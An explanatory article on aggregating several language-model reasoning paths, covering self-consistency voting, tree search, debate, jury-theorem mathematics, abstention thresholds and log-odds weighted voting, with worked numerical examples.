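# Tree search, consensus and weighted voting for combining the reasoning of several language-model agents

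## Single chains, multiple paths and ways to combine them

A large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, often gives different answers when asked the same question many times. Some techniques therefore collect several attempts at a question, from one model or from several, and reduce them to a single answer by counting votes, searching through partial solutions or letting the attempts influence one another. *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) groups most of these techniques under the name parallel reasoning. Developers use them mainly where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, multiple-choice tests and programming. Ten attempts take roughly ten times as much computation as one.

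### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is a single line of step-by-step reasoning that a model writes to reach an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by putting worked examples into the prompt, the text given to the model. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer. When the same example included its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Prompts with worked steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

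The gain in accuracy depends on writing the steps before the answer. When the researchers had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, or write its reasoning only after the answer, accuracy stayed near the level of ordinary prompting. Because the answer depends on the steps, an early mistake tends to carry through to it. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains from the model LaMDA 137B that ended in wrong answers. In 46% of them the reasoning was almost correct, with only a small fault such as a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. A second try seems more likely to fix the almost correct chains. Present-day reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they answer, write chains without any examples in the prompt, but each run still produces one chain that can go wrong at any step.

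### Why the same model gives different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The decoder, the part of the system that picks the next token, then draws one at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the draws vary less. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

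The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so one different draw near the beginning can change the course of the whole solution. Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as deterministic only "at least theoretically". Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a commercial service processes many users' requests together, and that the make-up of the batch, the numerical precision or the routing can shift the probabilities slightly before the decoder picks a token.

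Each attempt, with its steps and final answer, is a reasoning path. Every scheme for combining paths depends on variation between them, because ten identical paths contain no more information than one.

Descriptions of many schemes use the term "agents" where others use "samples". Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, defines agents as "prompted instances" of a language model that discuss a task. Becker's experiments used three agents with different expert roles, all running the same Llama 3 model. Hydari and Iqbal use the word for a larger system, a model inside a loop that plans, calls tools, observes the results and updates its state. For combining answers, it is enough to define an agent as one running instance of a model with its own prompt and context. Several agents may share the same model. Ten agents that run the same model with different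 prompts therefore differ from ten samples of one prompt only in the text that each instance receives.

### Self-consistency

Aggregation is any rule that turns several paths into one answer. The simplest widely used rule comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompt a model for a chain of thought, sample $m$ paths independently at a temperature above zero, discard the reasoning, and return the most common final answer:

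$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of path $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this a majority vote, but it is a plurality vote, because the most common answer wins even if well under half the paths give it.

In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled paths reached 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. This is an empirical claim,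 and it fails when the model is more likely to make one particular mistake than to find the correct solution.

There is also a probabilistic reading. For a question $q$, a model assigns each answer a total probability, summed over all the reasoning $r$ that could lead to it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

Computing that sum directly is infeasible, but the vote shares among sampled paths estimate it. As $m$ grows, the vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) presents an algorithm that approximately samples from a sharpened version of the model's distribution over answers, in which likely answers become even more likely, so it needs no final vote.

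In the original paper, self-consistency with 40 paths per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was 12.5 percentage points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 3.5 on the science questions of ARC-challenge. The baseline was one greedy chain, so self-consistency had 40 times as many attempts. A fairer test in the same paper gave both methods 40 attempts. On LaMDA 137B, a vote over 40 greedy chains, each from a different ordering of the prompt's examples, reached 19.2% on GSM8K, against 17.1% for one chain, while 40 sampled paths reached 27.7%. The source of the variety evidently mattered as well as the number of attempts. Wang, Wei and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 paths, which in most cases captured most of the gain.

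### Where paths can meet

Self-consistency combines reasoning paths only after all of them have finished. Other methods combine them earlier, and a practical way to sort the methods is by when they combine the paths.

Voting schemes run several reasoning paths separately, then choose among their final answers by a vote in which all paths count equally or some count more than others. Best-of-N is similar, but a separate scoring model rates each path and the system returns the top-rated one, even if all the others reach a different answer.

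Tree search combines partial solutions. The model proposes several first steps, a state evaluator (a model call or a trained scorer) rates them, and the search continues only from the better ones. Tree of Thoughts is the best-known example. The search can drop a bad first step before the model generates a full solution from it. This addresses what Wang, Niu and colleagues call a "prefix trap", in which a model that has committed to a poor early step struggles to correct itself later.

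In debate and consensus schemes, each agent receives the others' answers and revises its own, either for a fixed number of rounds or until a required share of the agents agree. The paths are then no longer independent, and the group may finish with an answer that no agent gave at the start.

Published classifications group these methods differently. The survey by Wang, Niu and colleagues classes voting, best-of-N and tree search as non-interactive, because their paths do not communicate, and debate as interactive. Becker groups methods by whether a decision is reached through voting, consensus or tree search. Becker puts self-consistency under consensus, while the survey describes it as a voting process.

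"Tree-of-Thought consensus" can refer to different algorithms. In *Improving LLM Reasoning with Multi-Agent Tree-of-Thought Validator Agent* (2024), several agents each run a tree search, a validator accepts or rejects each finished path, and the accepted paths vote. If no answer wins a majority, a new round begins. The system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) instead merges the agents' finished reasoning into one tree, examines the points where the branches diverge and weighs the evidence there, so that a correct minority can prevail over a larger group that shares an error.

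"Probabilistic voting" is just as broad, because the term doesn't specify which probability is used or how it enters the vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried weighting each path by the probability the model assigned to its text. Among later methods in the survey, DeepConf weights votes by the model's internal confidence scores, and Soft Self-Consistency replaces the vote count with aggregated generation probabilities.

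### Coverage and headroom

All these methods are based on the claim that a model can often produce a correct answer that a single pass does not return, so combining paths uses ability the model already has. Testing this claim requires measuring separately whether any path produces a correct answer and whether the method selects it.

Take an invented question. A tank holds 240 litres. A pump adds 15 litres a minute, and after four minutes a leak opens that lets out 3 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill? The first four minutes bring 60 litres, and the other 180 arrive at 12 litres a minute, which takes 15 minutes, so the answer is 19. Suppose that ten sampled paths give these answers:

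| Answer | Reasoning | Paths, first model | Paths, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Correct | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | Leak runs from the start | 3 | 5 |
| 16 | Ignores the leak | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | Leaves out the first four minutes | 1 | 1 |

A single path from the first model is right four times in ten, but a plurality vote over its ten paths returns 19. A vote over the second model's paths returns 20, although three of them give the correct answer.

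Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one path is correct. The tank question is covered for both models, but the vote succeeds for only one of them. Headroom is the share of questions that a single chain gets wrong, which is the most that any scheme can add. Suppose a single chain answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and ten paths, including that chain, cover 85. The headroom is 30 points. A rule that only selects among those ten paths could gain at most 15 of them, by picking a correct path whenever there is one. Tree search or debate might reach some of the other 15, since they can generate answers that the ten paths do not contain.

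Coverage grows quickly with the number of paths when each has some chance of success. If every path has a 30% chance on a question, ten independent paths include a correct one with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, about 97%. An average success rate of 30% across a whole benchmark promises much less. If the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, the average is still 30%, but coverage with ten paths stops at 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the general form, in which $\theta$ is the success rate on a question and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions:

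$$\text{coverage}(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^n\right]$$

They prove that this never exceeds the figure calculated from the average rate.

Sampling more reasoning paths makes it more likely that at least one reaches the right answer, but picking out that answer can remain difficult. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled Llama 3 8B up to 10,000 times on each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark harder than GSM8K. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with the better of their two selection methods, voting and a learned scorer, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of that coverage may be luck, because a path counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. Selection is easier when software can check the answers.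 On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250, because the tests could identify a working fix.

*ScaleDiag* (2026) reports a similar result for models that must find the right location on a computer screen. With eight samples per item, always choosing a correct location when one was sampled would have beaten greedy decoding by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points across four models. Choosing the most central sampled location changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. Bay and Yearick call this difference between coverage and selection the identifiability gap.

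Headroom puts the early results of self-consistency in proportion. These are the GSM8K scores that Wang, Wei and colleagues reported, with the gain also expressed as a share of headroom:

| Model | One greedy chain (%) | Vote over 40 paths (%) | Gain (points) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 13% |
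| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 | 45% |

Voting did little for the weakest model, which had the most room to improve but seldom reached a correct answer. The two strongest models were still far from a perfect score in 2022, and voting closed over 40% of that gap. In the 2024 validator paper, single chains from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.2% and 89.4% on the same benchmark. That left less than 11 points to gain, so no scheme could have matched PaLM's 17.9-point gain on either model.

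## Counting votes across reasoning paths

Whether a plurality vote beats a single path depends on how often the model is right about the question and on how its wrong paths divide among the other answers. Most of the mathematics of such votes comes from the study of juries and elections.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result about groups that choose between two options, one of them correct. It rests on two premises. Every voter picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. The voters' successes are also independent, so knowing that one voter is right does not change the odds for another. Under these premises a majority grows more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. For an odd number of voters $n$, that chance is the probability that more than half of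 them are right:

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

If five independent votes are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Majority accuracy improves much more slowly with group size when each vote's accuracy is just above 50%. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that voters who are right 51% of the time need a group of 1,001 to reach 73.7%. Below 50%, majority voting lowers accuracy, and five independent votes at 40% give a correct majority 31.7% of the time.

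The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As voters are added, the share of correct votes approaches $p$, so if $p$ is above one half, that share ends up above one half too.

Sampled paths may not be independent even though they do not read one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still err together because of common causes, such as shared misleading evidence. For samples from one model, the common causes are the model, the prompt and the question. If all three stay fixed, each sample is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, and independence holds. But then $p$ has to exceed one half on that particular question, and a model that is right 60% of the time across a benchmark may succeed one time in ten on some of its questions. *Jury Theorems* describes the same dilemma for human juries,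 where the conditions that make independence plausible tend to make competence implausible. Agents that run different models can also share errors, which lowers the value of each added vote.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Suppose a benchmark has two possible answers per question. The model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but voting no longer gives the figures of the theorem:

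| Votes | Accuracy on the easier half (%) | Accuracy on the harder half (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 63.0 |
| 17 | 99.7 | 19.9 | 59.8 |
| 101 | almost 100 | about 2 | about 51 |

The average peaks at five votes, and by 17 votes the scheme does worse than a single path. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses a formula for the effect of two extra votes that explains the turn. Going from $2m+1$ to $2m+3$ votes changes accuracy on a question by

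$$P_{2m+3}(p) - P_{2m+1}(p) = \binom{2m+1}{m+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Two extra votes can overturn the result only when the existing majority leads by a single vote. Accuracy rises with more votes if the model is usually right and falls if it is usually wrong, as the sign of the factor $2p-1$ shows. The factor $[p(1-p)]^{m+1}$ determines how quickly this effect fades, which is more slowly the closer $p$ is to one half. Here $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 on the easier questions and 0.24 on the harder ones, so the gains shrink faster than the losses. Going from one vote to three, the easier half gains 9.6 points and the harder half loses 4.8. Going from five to seven, the easier half gains 2.5 points and the harder half loses 2.8.

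Liu worked out every accuracy curve that voting between two answers can produce. Five mixtures, all with a single-path accuracy of exactly 75%, show how far the curves can differ:

| Mixture of questions | Accuracy as votes increase |
|---|---|
| 3/4 always right, 1/4 always wrong | Stays at 75% |
| 2/3 always right, 1/3 right 25% of the time | Falls towards 66.7% |
| 7/12 always right, 5/24 right 60% of the time, 5/24 right 20% of the time | Dips to 73.8% at five votes, then rises towards 79.2% |
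| 7/10 right 90% of the time, 3/10 right 40% of the time | Rises to 78.9% at five votes, then falls towards 70% |
| 24/49 always right, 25/49 right 51% of the time | Rises very slowly towards 100%, with about 78.6% at 101 votes |

A curve can reverse direction infinitely often, although its movements never total more than 50 points. Liu also proved that measuring a curve at a finite set of vote counts is not enough, in general, to determine its limit. So a developer who sees a gain from one vote to five cannot assume that 50 votes will do better still.

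Extra votes never lower the average accuracy if, at every distance from 50%, at least as many questions lie above as below. This means at least as many questions at 60% as at 40%, at least as many at 80% as at 20%, and so on. The mixture in the first table fails this test because half its questions are at 40% and none are at 60%. With two possible answers and a coin toss for ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it, so adding a fourth vote to three doesn't change the accuracy.

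### Plurality with more than two answers

Most reasoning questions have more than two possible answers, and then a path can be right less than half the time and still belong to the largest group. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to this case. If each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one, the correct option is the likeliest plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added. Some of their calculations, which count only outright wins and no ties:

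| Chance of picking the correct option, then each wrong one (%) | 11 voters (%) | 51 voters (%) | 101 voters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 41.0 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 51.2 | 77.0 | 87.3 |
| 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 36.0 | 65.3 | 81.2 |
| 35, 20, 15, 15, 15 | 50.6 | 88.3 | 97.4 |

With 101 voters, a rule requiring more than half of the votes would almost never return the correct option in any of these cases. The correct option's lead over the most popular wrong answer matters more than how far its vote share is from 50%.

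Liu considers a question with three options, where each path picks the correct one with probability $q$. If $q$ = 40% and the other 60% all goes to one wrong option, a vote among three paths is right 35.2% of the time, and accuracy falls towards zero as votes are added. If the 60% instead splits evenly between the two wrong options, each path is still right 40% of the time, but a vote among three is right 42.4% of the time, and accuracy rises towards 100%.

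The accuracy of a plurality vote depends partly on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) consider 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct, from which nine are drawn at random to vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong answers agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. A log that records only "right" or "wrong" for each path therefore cannot show how well voting would have worked. On SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice test of graduate knowledge, such logs from four configurations of recent reasoning models left the accuracy of a nine-vote plurality uncertain by 16 to 33 percentage points. This uncertainty fell by more than half when the logs also recorded how many paths gave no valid answer and how many options each question had.

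Scoring a question as solved only when most paths are right also underestimates the accuracy of plurality voting. Across 104 combinations of model and task, Gui and colleagues found that plurality accuracy exceeded this strict-majority score by a median of 5.78 points. They found that increasing the number of votes from 9 to 17 added only 0.19 to 0.56 points on SuperGPQA.

Software must decide which outputs give the same answer before it counts votes, and this step can matter more than the number of votes. On 500 MATH problems, one method of extracting the final answer left 36.5% of a small model's outputs with no usable answer, and voting accuracy dropped from 54.9% to 37.4%. Treating invalid outputs as votes for the same wrong answer, instead of as abstentions, changed accuracy by up to 49 points on older logs where invalid outputs were common, but made almost no difference on SuperGPQA,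 where they were rare.

### Convergence to the modal answer

Voting has the same limit whether a question has two possible answers or many. Suppose one answer is strictly more probable than every other, and let $g$ be the gap between its probability and the runner-up's. As the number of paths grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. If every share differs from its probability by less than $g/2$, the most probable answer must be in the lead. The chance that the shares are this close approaches 1, so with enough paths the vote almost always returns the most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct.

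Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. When a model's most common answer is wrong but the correct answer sometimes appears, more sampling pushes coverage towards 100% and voting accuracy towards zero. Suppose the second model's ten answers to the tank question reflected its true probabilities, 50% for 20 minutes and 30% for the correct 19. A single path would then be right 30% of the time, but a vote over very many paths would almost always choose 20 minutes.

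The limit also gives a formula for the gain from unlimited voting. Let $\theta$ be the single-path success rate on a question. A question with a correct modal answer gains $1-\theta$, and a question with a wrong one loses $\theta$. So the total gain is

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{mode correct}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\theta\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{mode wrong}}\big]$$

For the mixture of 80% and 40% questions, the change is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, so accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

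Bay and Yearick measured the limit of voting on stored answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that had attempted 500 MATH problems 256 times each. A single path was right about 27% of the time. The plurality vote levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 paths, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct path. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so with many paths a strict majority rule would have been less accurate than a single path. More than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems where only a minority of paths were correct but the errors were scattered.

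Stronger models are more accurate, but voting still cannot select a correct answer that none of their reasoning paths reached. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 answers per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time, so no way of counting those 16 answers could have corrected most of the failures.

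### When voting lowers accuracy

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on difficult questions. The study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each has four options, and experts wrote the wrong ones to look plausible. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question about 64 times at temperature 0.7. For every question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-path vote with that of a single path. Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and publicly committed to them before testing them on the other 151.

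| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one path | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 paths | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average. This is possible because a question can lose no more than its single-path accuracy. If the model is right 10% of the time and usually picks the same wrong option, voting lowers its accuracy by at most ten points, while a question that goes from 35% to nearly 100% gains about 65 points. The count of harmed questions gives a loss of two points the same weight as a loss of 47, so it overstates the harm to a user who cares about the total score. It is more useful to someone who needs a particular answer to be right.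 Chemistry had the highest rate of harm for both models (66.7% and 68.8%) and biology the lowest, though biology had only 19 questions. Llama's results are also weaker evidence, since guessing would score 25%.

A natural remedy is to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Using the answer key to choose the best number of paths for each question would have raised Qwen to 48.6% and Llama to 44.0%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same samples were used to choose the number of paths and to score the result. Bahuguna estimated the realistic room for improvement over a single path at 10 to 14 points and looked for a low-compute signal that could achieve this without the answer key.

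The first rule tested used agreement among paths to decide how many to sample. It drew eight paths, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about a tenth of a point below plain voting, but used roughly a third fewer samples. On the questions with the strongest agreement, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's winning answer was right more often on the questions with the weakest agreement.

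The second signal was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its average over a chain of about 600 tokens mostly reflected the wording of the explanation, and the one token that held the answer had little effect on it. Rules based on entropy did no better than existing schemes.

The third signal was the model's confidence at the answer token. The model was nearly certain every time. Even paths that disagreed with the most common answer chose their own option at median odds of several hundred million to one over the next best. Across questions, correct paths were slightly more likely to show very high confidence, but Bahuguna detected no difference within a single question, where a vote has to choose between competing answers. Bahuguna did not build a voting rule from this signal, and more elaborate rules might still extract something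 from it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, help to explain why agreement is such a weak guide to correctness. They looked only at votes that had returned a wrong answer. For each question, they used the model's other runs to estimate how often it gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes from those estimates. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement behind the wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. It is unclear why the GPT-4.1 figures are lower, because that data came from a different sampling procedure. In most cases, a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to produce a confident wrong vote. The GPQA results with small models do not show how often voting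 hurts reasoning models. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models but could not get usable answers at an affordable output limit.

### Agreement thresholds and abstention

A voting scheme can abstain when fewer than $k$ of $n$ paths agree on an answer, and pass the question to a person or a stronger system. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes such schemes with three quantities. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and yield is the share answered at all. Trust is the share of the given answers that are correct, so it equals accuracy divided by yield.

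Five votes at 60% accuracy between two answers show the trade:

| Votes required | Accuracy (%) | Yield (%) | Trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 68.3 | 100 | 68.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 33.7 | 42.4 | 79.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 88.4 |

Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so accuracy and yield never increase. Trust rises here because unanimous errors are rarer than unanimous successes. On a question the model gets right 40% of the time, trust instead falls from 31.7% when three votes are required to 11.6% when five are required.

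A threshold helps on a whole benchmark only if the correct answers attract stronger agreement than the wrong ones, as they do in the mixture of 80% and 40% questions. With 101 votes and a threshold of 71, nearly all the easier questions pass because about 80% of their votes agree, and nearly all the harder ones fail because the wrong answer gets only about 60%. Trust is then about 98% and yield about 51%, whereas a plain vote over the same 101 paths is right about 51% of the time. If the wrong answers on the harder questions also drew 80% of the votes, no threshold could separate the two groups.

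Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested voting thresholds on arithmetic and medical records. For arithmetic, 50 instances of Llama 3 70B answered without writing out their steps. Voting did not improve accuracy over a single instance, but stricter thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on expressions with several operations. When the model could write out its steps, voting also improved accuracy.

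In the medical test, copies of the much smaller Llama 3 8B read 500 notes on heart-surgery patients and extracted three findings, which the researchers checked against echocardiogram reports:

| Finding | Accuracy, one path (%) | Accuracy, vote (%) | Trust, strictest threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping capacity of the left ventricle | 94 | 94 | 98 |
| Severity of mitral valve narrowing | 85 | 89 | 94 |
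| Severity of mitral valve leakage | 70 | 74 | 93 |

On the hardest item, the gain from abstaining was several times the gain from voting. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe the resulting loss of yield as relatively modest. How much loss is acceptable depends on how much work the unanswered questions leave. In a hospital, for example, someone still has to read the notes to answer them.

In Bahuguna's GPQA results, answering only the questions on which at least 75% of paths agreed would have raised Qwen's trust from about 37% to 52.5%, with 59 of the 198 questions answered. The same rule would have lowered Llama's trust slightly, from 31% to 28.6%. The threshold therefore needs testing on labelled questions from the same task and model, and 90% agreement among paths does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

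A threshold can also control when new evidence may replace the result of a vote. Ma and Zhang kept the answer from their 16 votes unless at least $k$ of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the further attempts were more reasoning by the same model, they rarely changed the answer, and never did so at $k$ = 7 or 8. Programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran were more useful. Per 100 cases, they corrected 2.81 errors and introduced 0.67 at $k$ = 5, and corrected 2.59 and introduced none at $k$ = 6.

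Stricter agreement did not always make the replacements more reliable. When a more accurate model supplied the further attempts, 84% of the replacements at $k$ = 7 corrected an error, compared with 54% at $k$ = 8. The 54% figure comes from only five questions, too few to show that unanimity is worse.

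## Weighting votes by probability or reliability

A plurality vote counts every path equally. A weighted vote gives path $i$ a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer whose paths have the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

In probabilistic voting, $w_i$ usually comes from one of three sources:

| Source of the weight | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
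| The model's own probabilities | How confident the model was in this path | Token probabilities or an extra prompt |
| An agent's past accuracy | How often this agent is right in general | Questions with known answers, or an indirect estimate |
| A trained scorer | How sound this path's reasoning looks | A second model, and usually known answers to calibrate it |

Other schemes ask each agent for a probability for every possible answer and combine those distributions, which statisticians call opinion pooling.

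Weighting affects a vote only if the weights differ. Ten samples from one model with the same prompt all have the same expected accuracy on a question, so weights based on past accuracy would be equal. Any useful weight has to come from the individual reasoning paths.

### Log-odds weights for independent agents

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely to be correct, and several agents answer it with independent errors. If an agent with accuracy $p$ picks A, that choice is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely when A is correct as when B is. For independent agents these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote with

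$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies this rule and credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving that no other rule makes fewer errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies the same derivation to ensembles of language models. An agent that is right with probability p has weight ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for an agent that guesses, 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time and 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time. An agent that is right 30% of the time has weight −0.85, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B.

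If three agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points less than the strong agent alone. That total includes the cases where all three are right (32.4%), where the strong agent and exactly one weak agent are right (43.2%), and where only the two weak agents are right (3.6%). Under the optimal weights, the strong agent has 2.20 and the two weak agents have 0.81 between them, so the strong agent decides every question. It is right 80% of the time even when both weak agents disagree with it. Six agents at 60% could overrule it if they all agreed, but adding six such agents to the strong one raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%.

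With a smaller gap in skill, such as agents that are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, any two agents outweigh the third. The weighted vote then gives the same answers as the equal vote and is right 82.6% of the time. With three agents that are all better than chance, optimal weighting always amounts to either following the best agent or taking an equal vote.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the weight to questions with $K$ options, for an agent with accuracy $x$:

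$$w = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

They call a vote with these weights Optimal Weight. With four options, the 90% agent still outweighs the pair, by 3.30 to 3.01. With six options, the pair wins by 4.03 to 3.81, because two agents are less likely to pick the same wrong answer by chance when there are more wrong answers.

Ai and colleagues proved that no rule is more accurate on average than the weighted vote if the agents' answers are independent given the correct answer and unaffected by the order of the options. Given the second assumption, shuffling the options at random makes each wrong position equally likely. Under both assumptions, the weighted vote is more accurate than any single agent unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If all agents are equally accurate, a plain vote is optimal.

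### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The weights require each agent's accuracy, which normally takes labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues propose to estimate it from how often the agents agree. With two options, agents with accuracies $x$ and $y$ and independent errors agree at a rate

$$c = xy + (1-x)(1-y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2c - 1 = (2x-1)(2y-1)$$

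With three agents, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, if the agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the pairs agree 58%, 58% and 52% of the time, and those accuracies are the only solution in which every agent beats chance. A variant called OW-L estimates the accuracies by fitting them to the observed agreement rates.

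This method fails when agents share errors. Suppose the two weak agents come from the same model family and agree 80% of the time, because they often make the same mistake. Solving the equations then gives an estimated accuracy of about 89% for each of them and about 60% for the strong agent. The resulting vote follows the two weak agents whenever they agree. It is right 68% of the time, while the strong agent alone is right 90% of the time.

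A second algorithm, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), uses agreement rates without solving for accuracy. It reverses a rule Prelec and colleagues developed in 2017 for human crowds. Their rule predicts each agent's answer from the others' answers, then picks the option whose vote most exceeds the prediction. ISP makes the prediction from the answers the others did not give.

Ai and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that are always right and two that toss a coin. Suppose both reliable agents pick A and both guessers pick B, so a plain vote is tied. The reliable agents always agree, so the original rule predicts 2.33 votes for A. A gets only 2, so the rule returns B. The inverse prediction for A is 1.67 votes, which A exceeds, so ISP returns A. Over all cases in this example, the plain vote is right 87.5% of the time, the original rule 75%, and ISP 100%.

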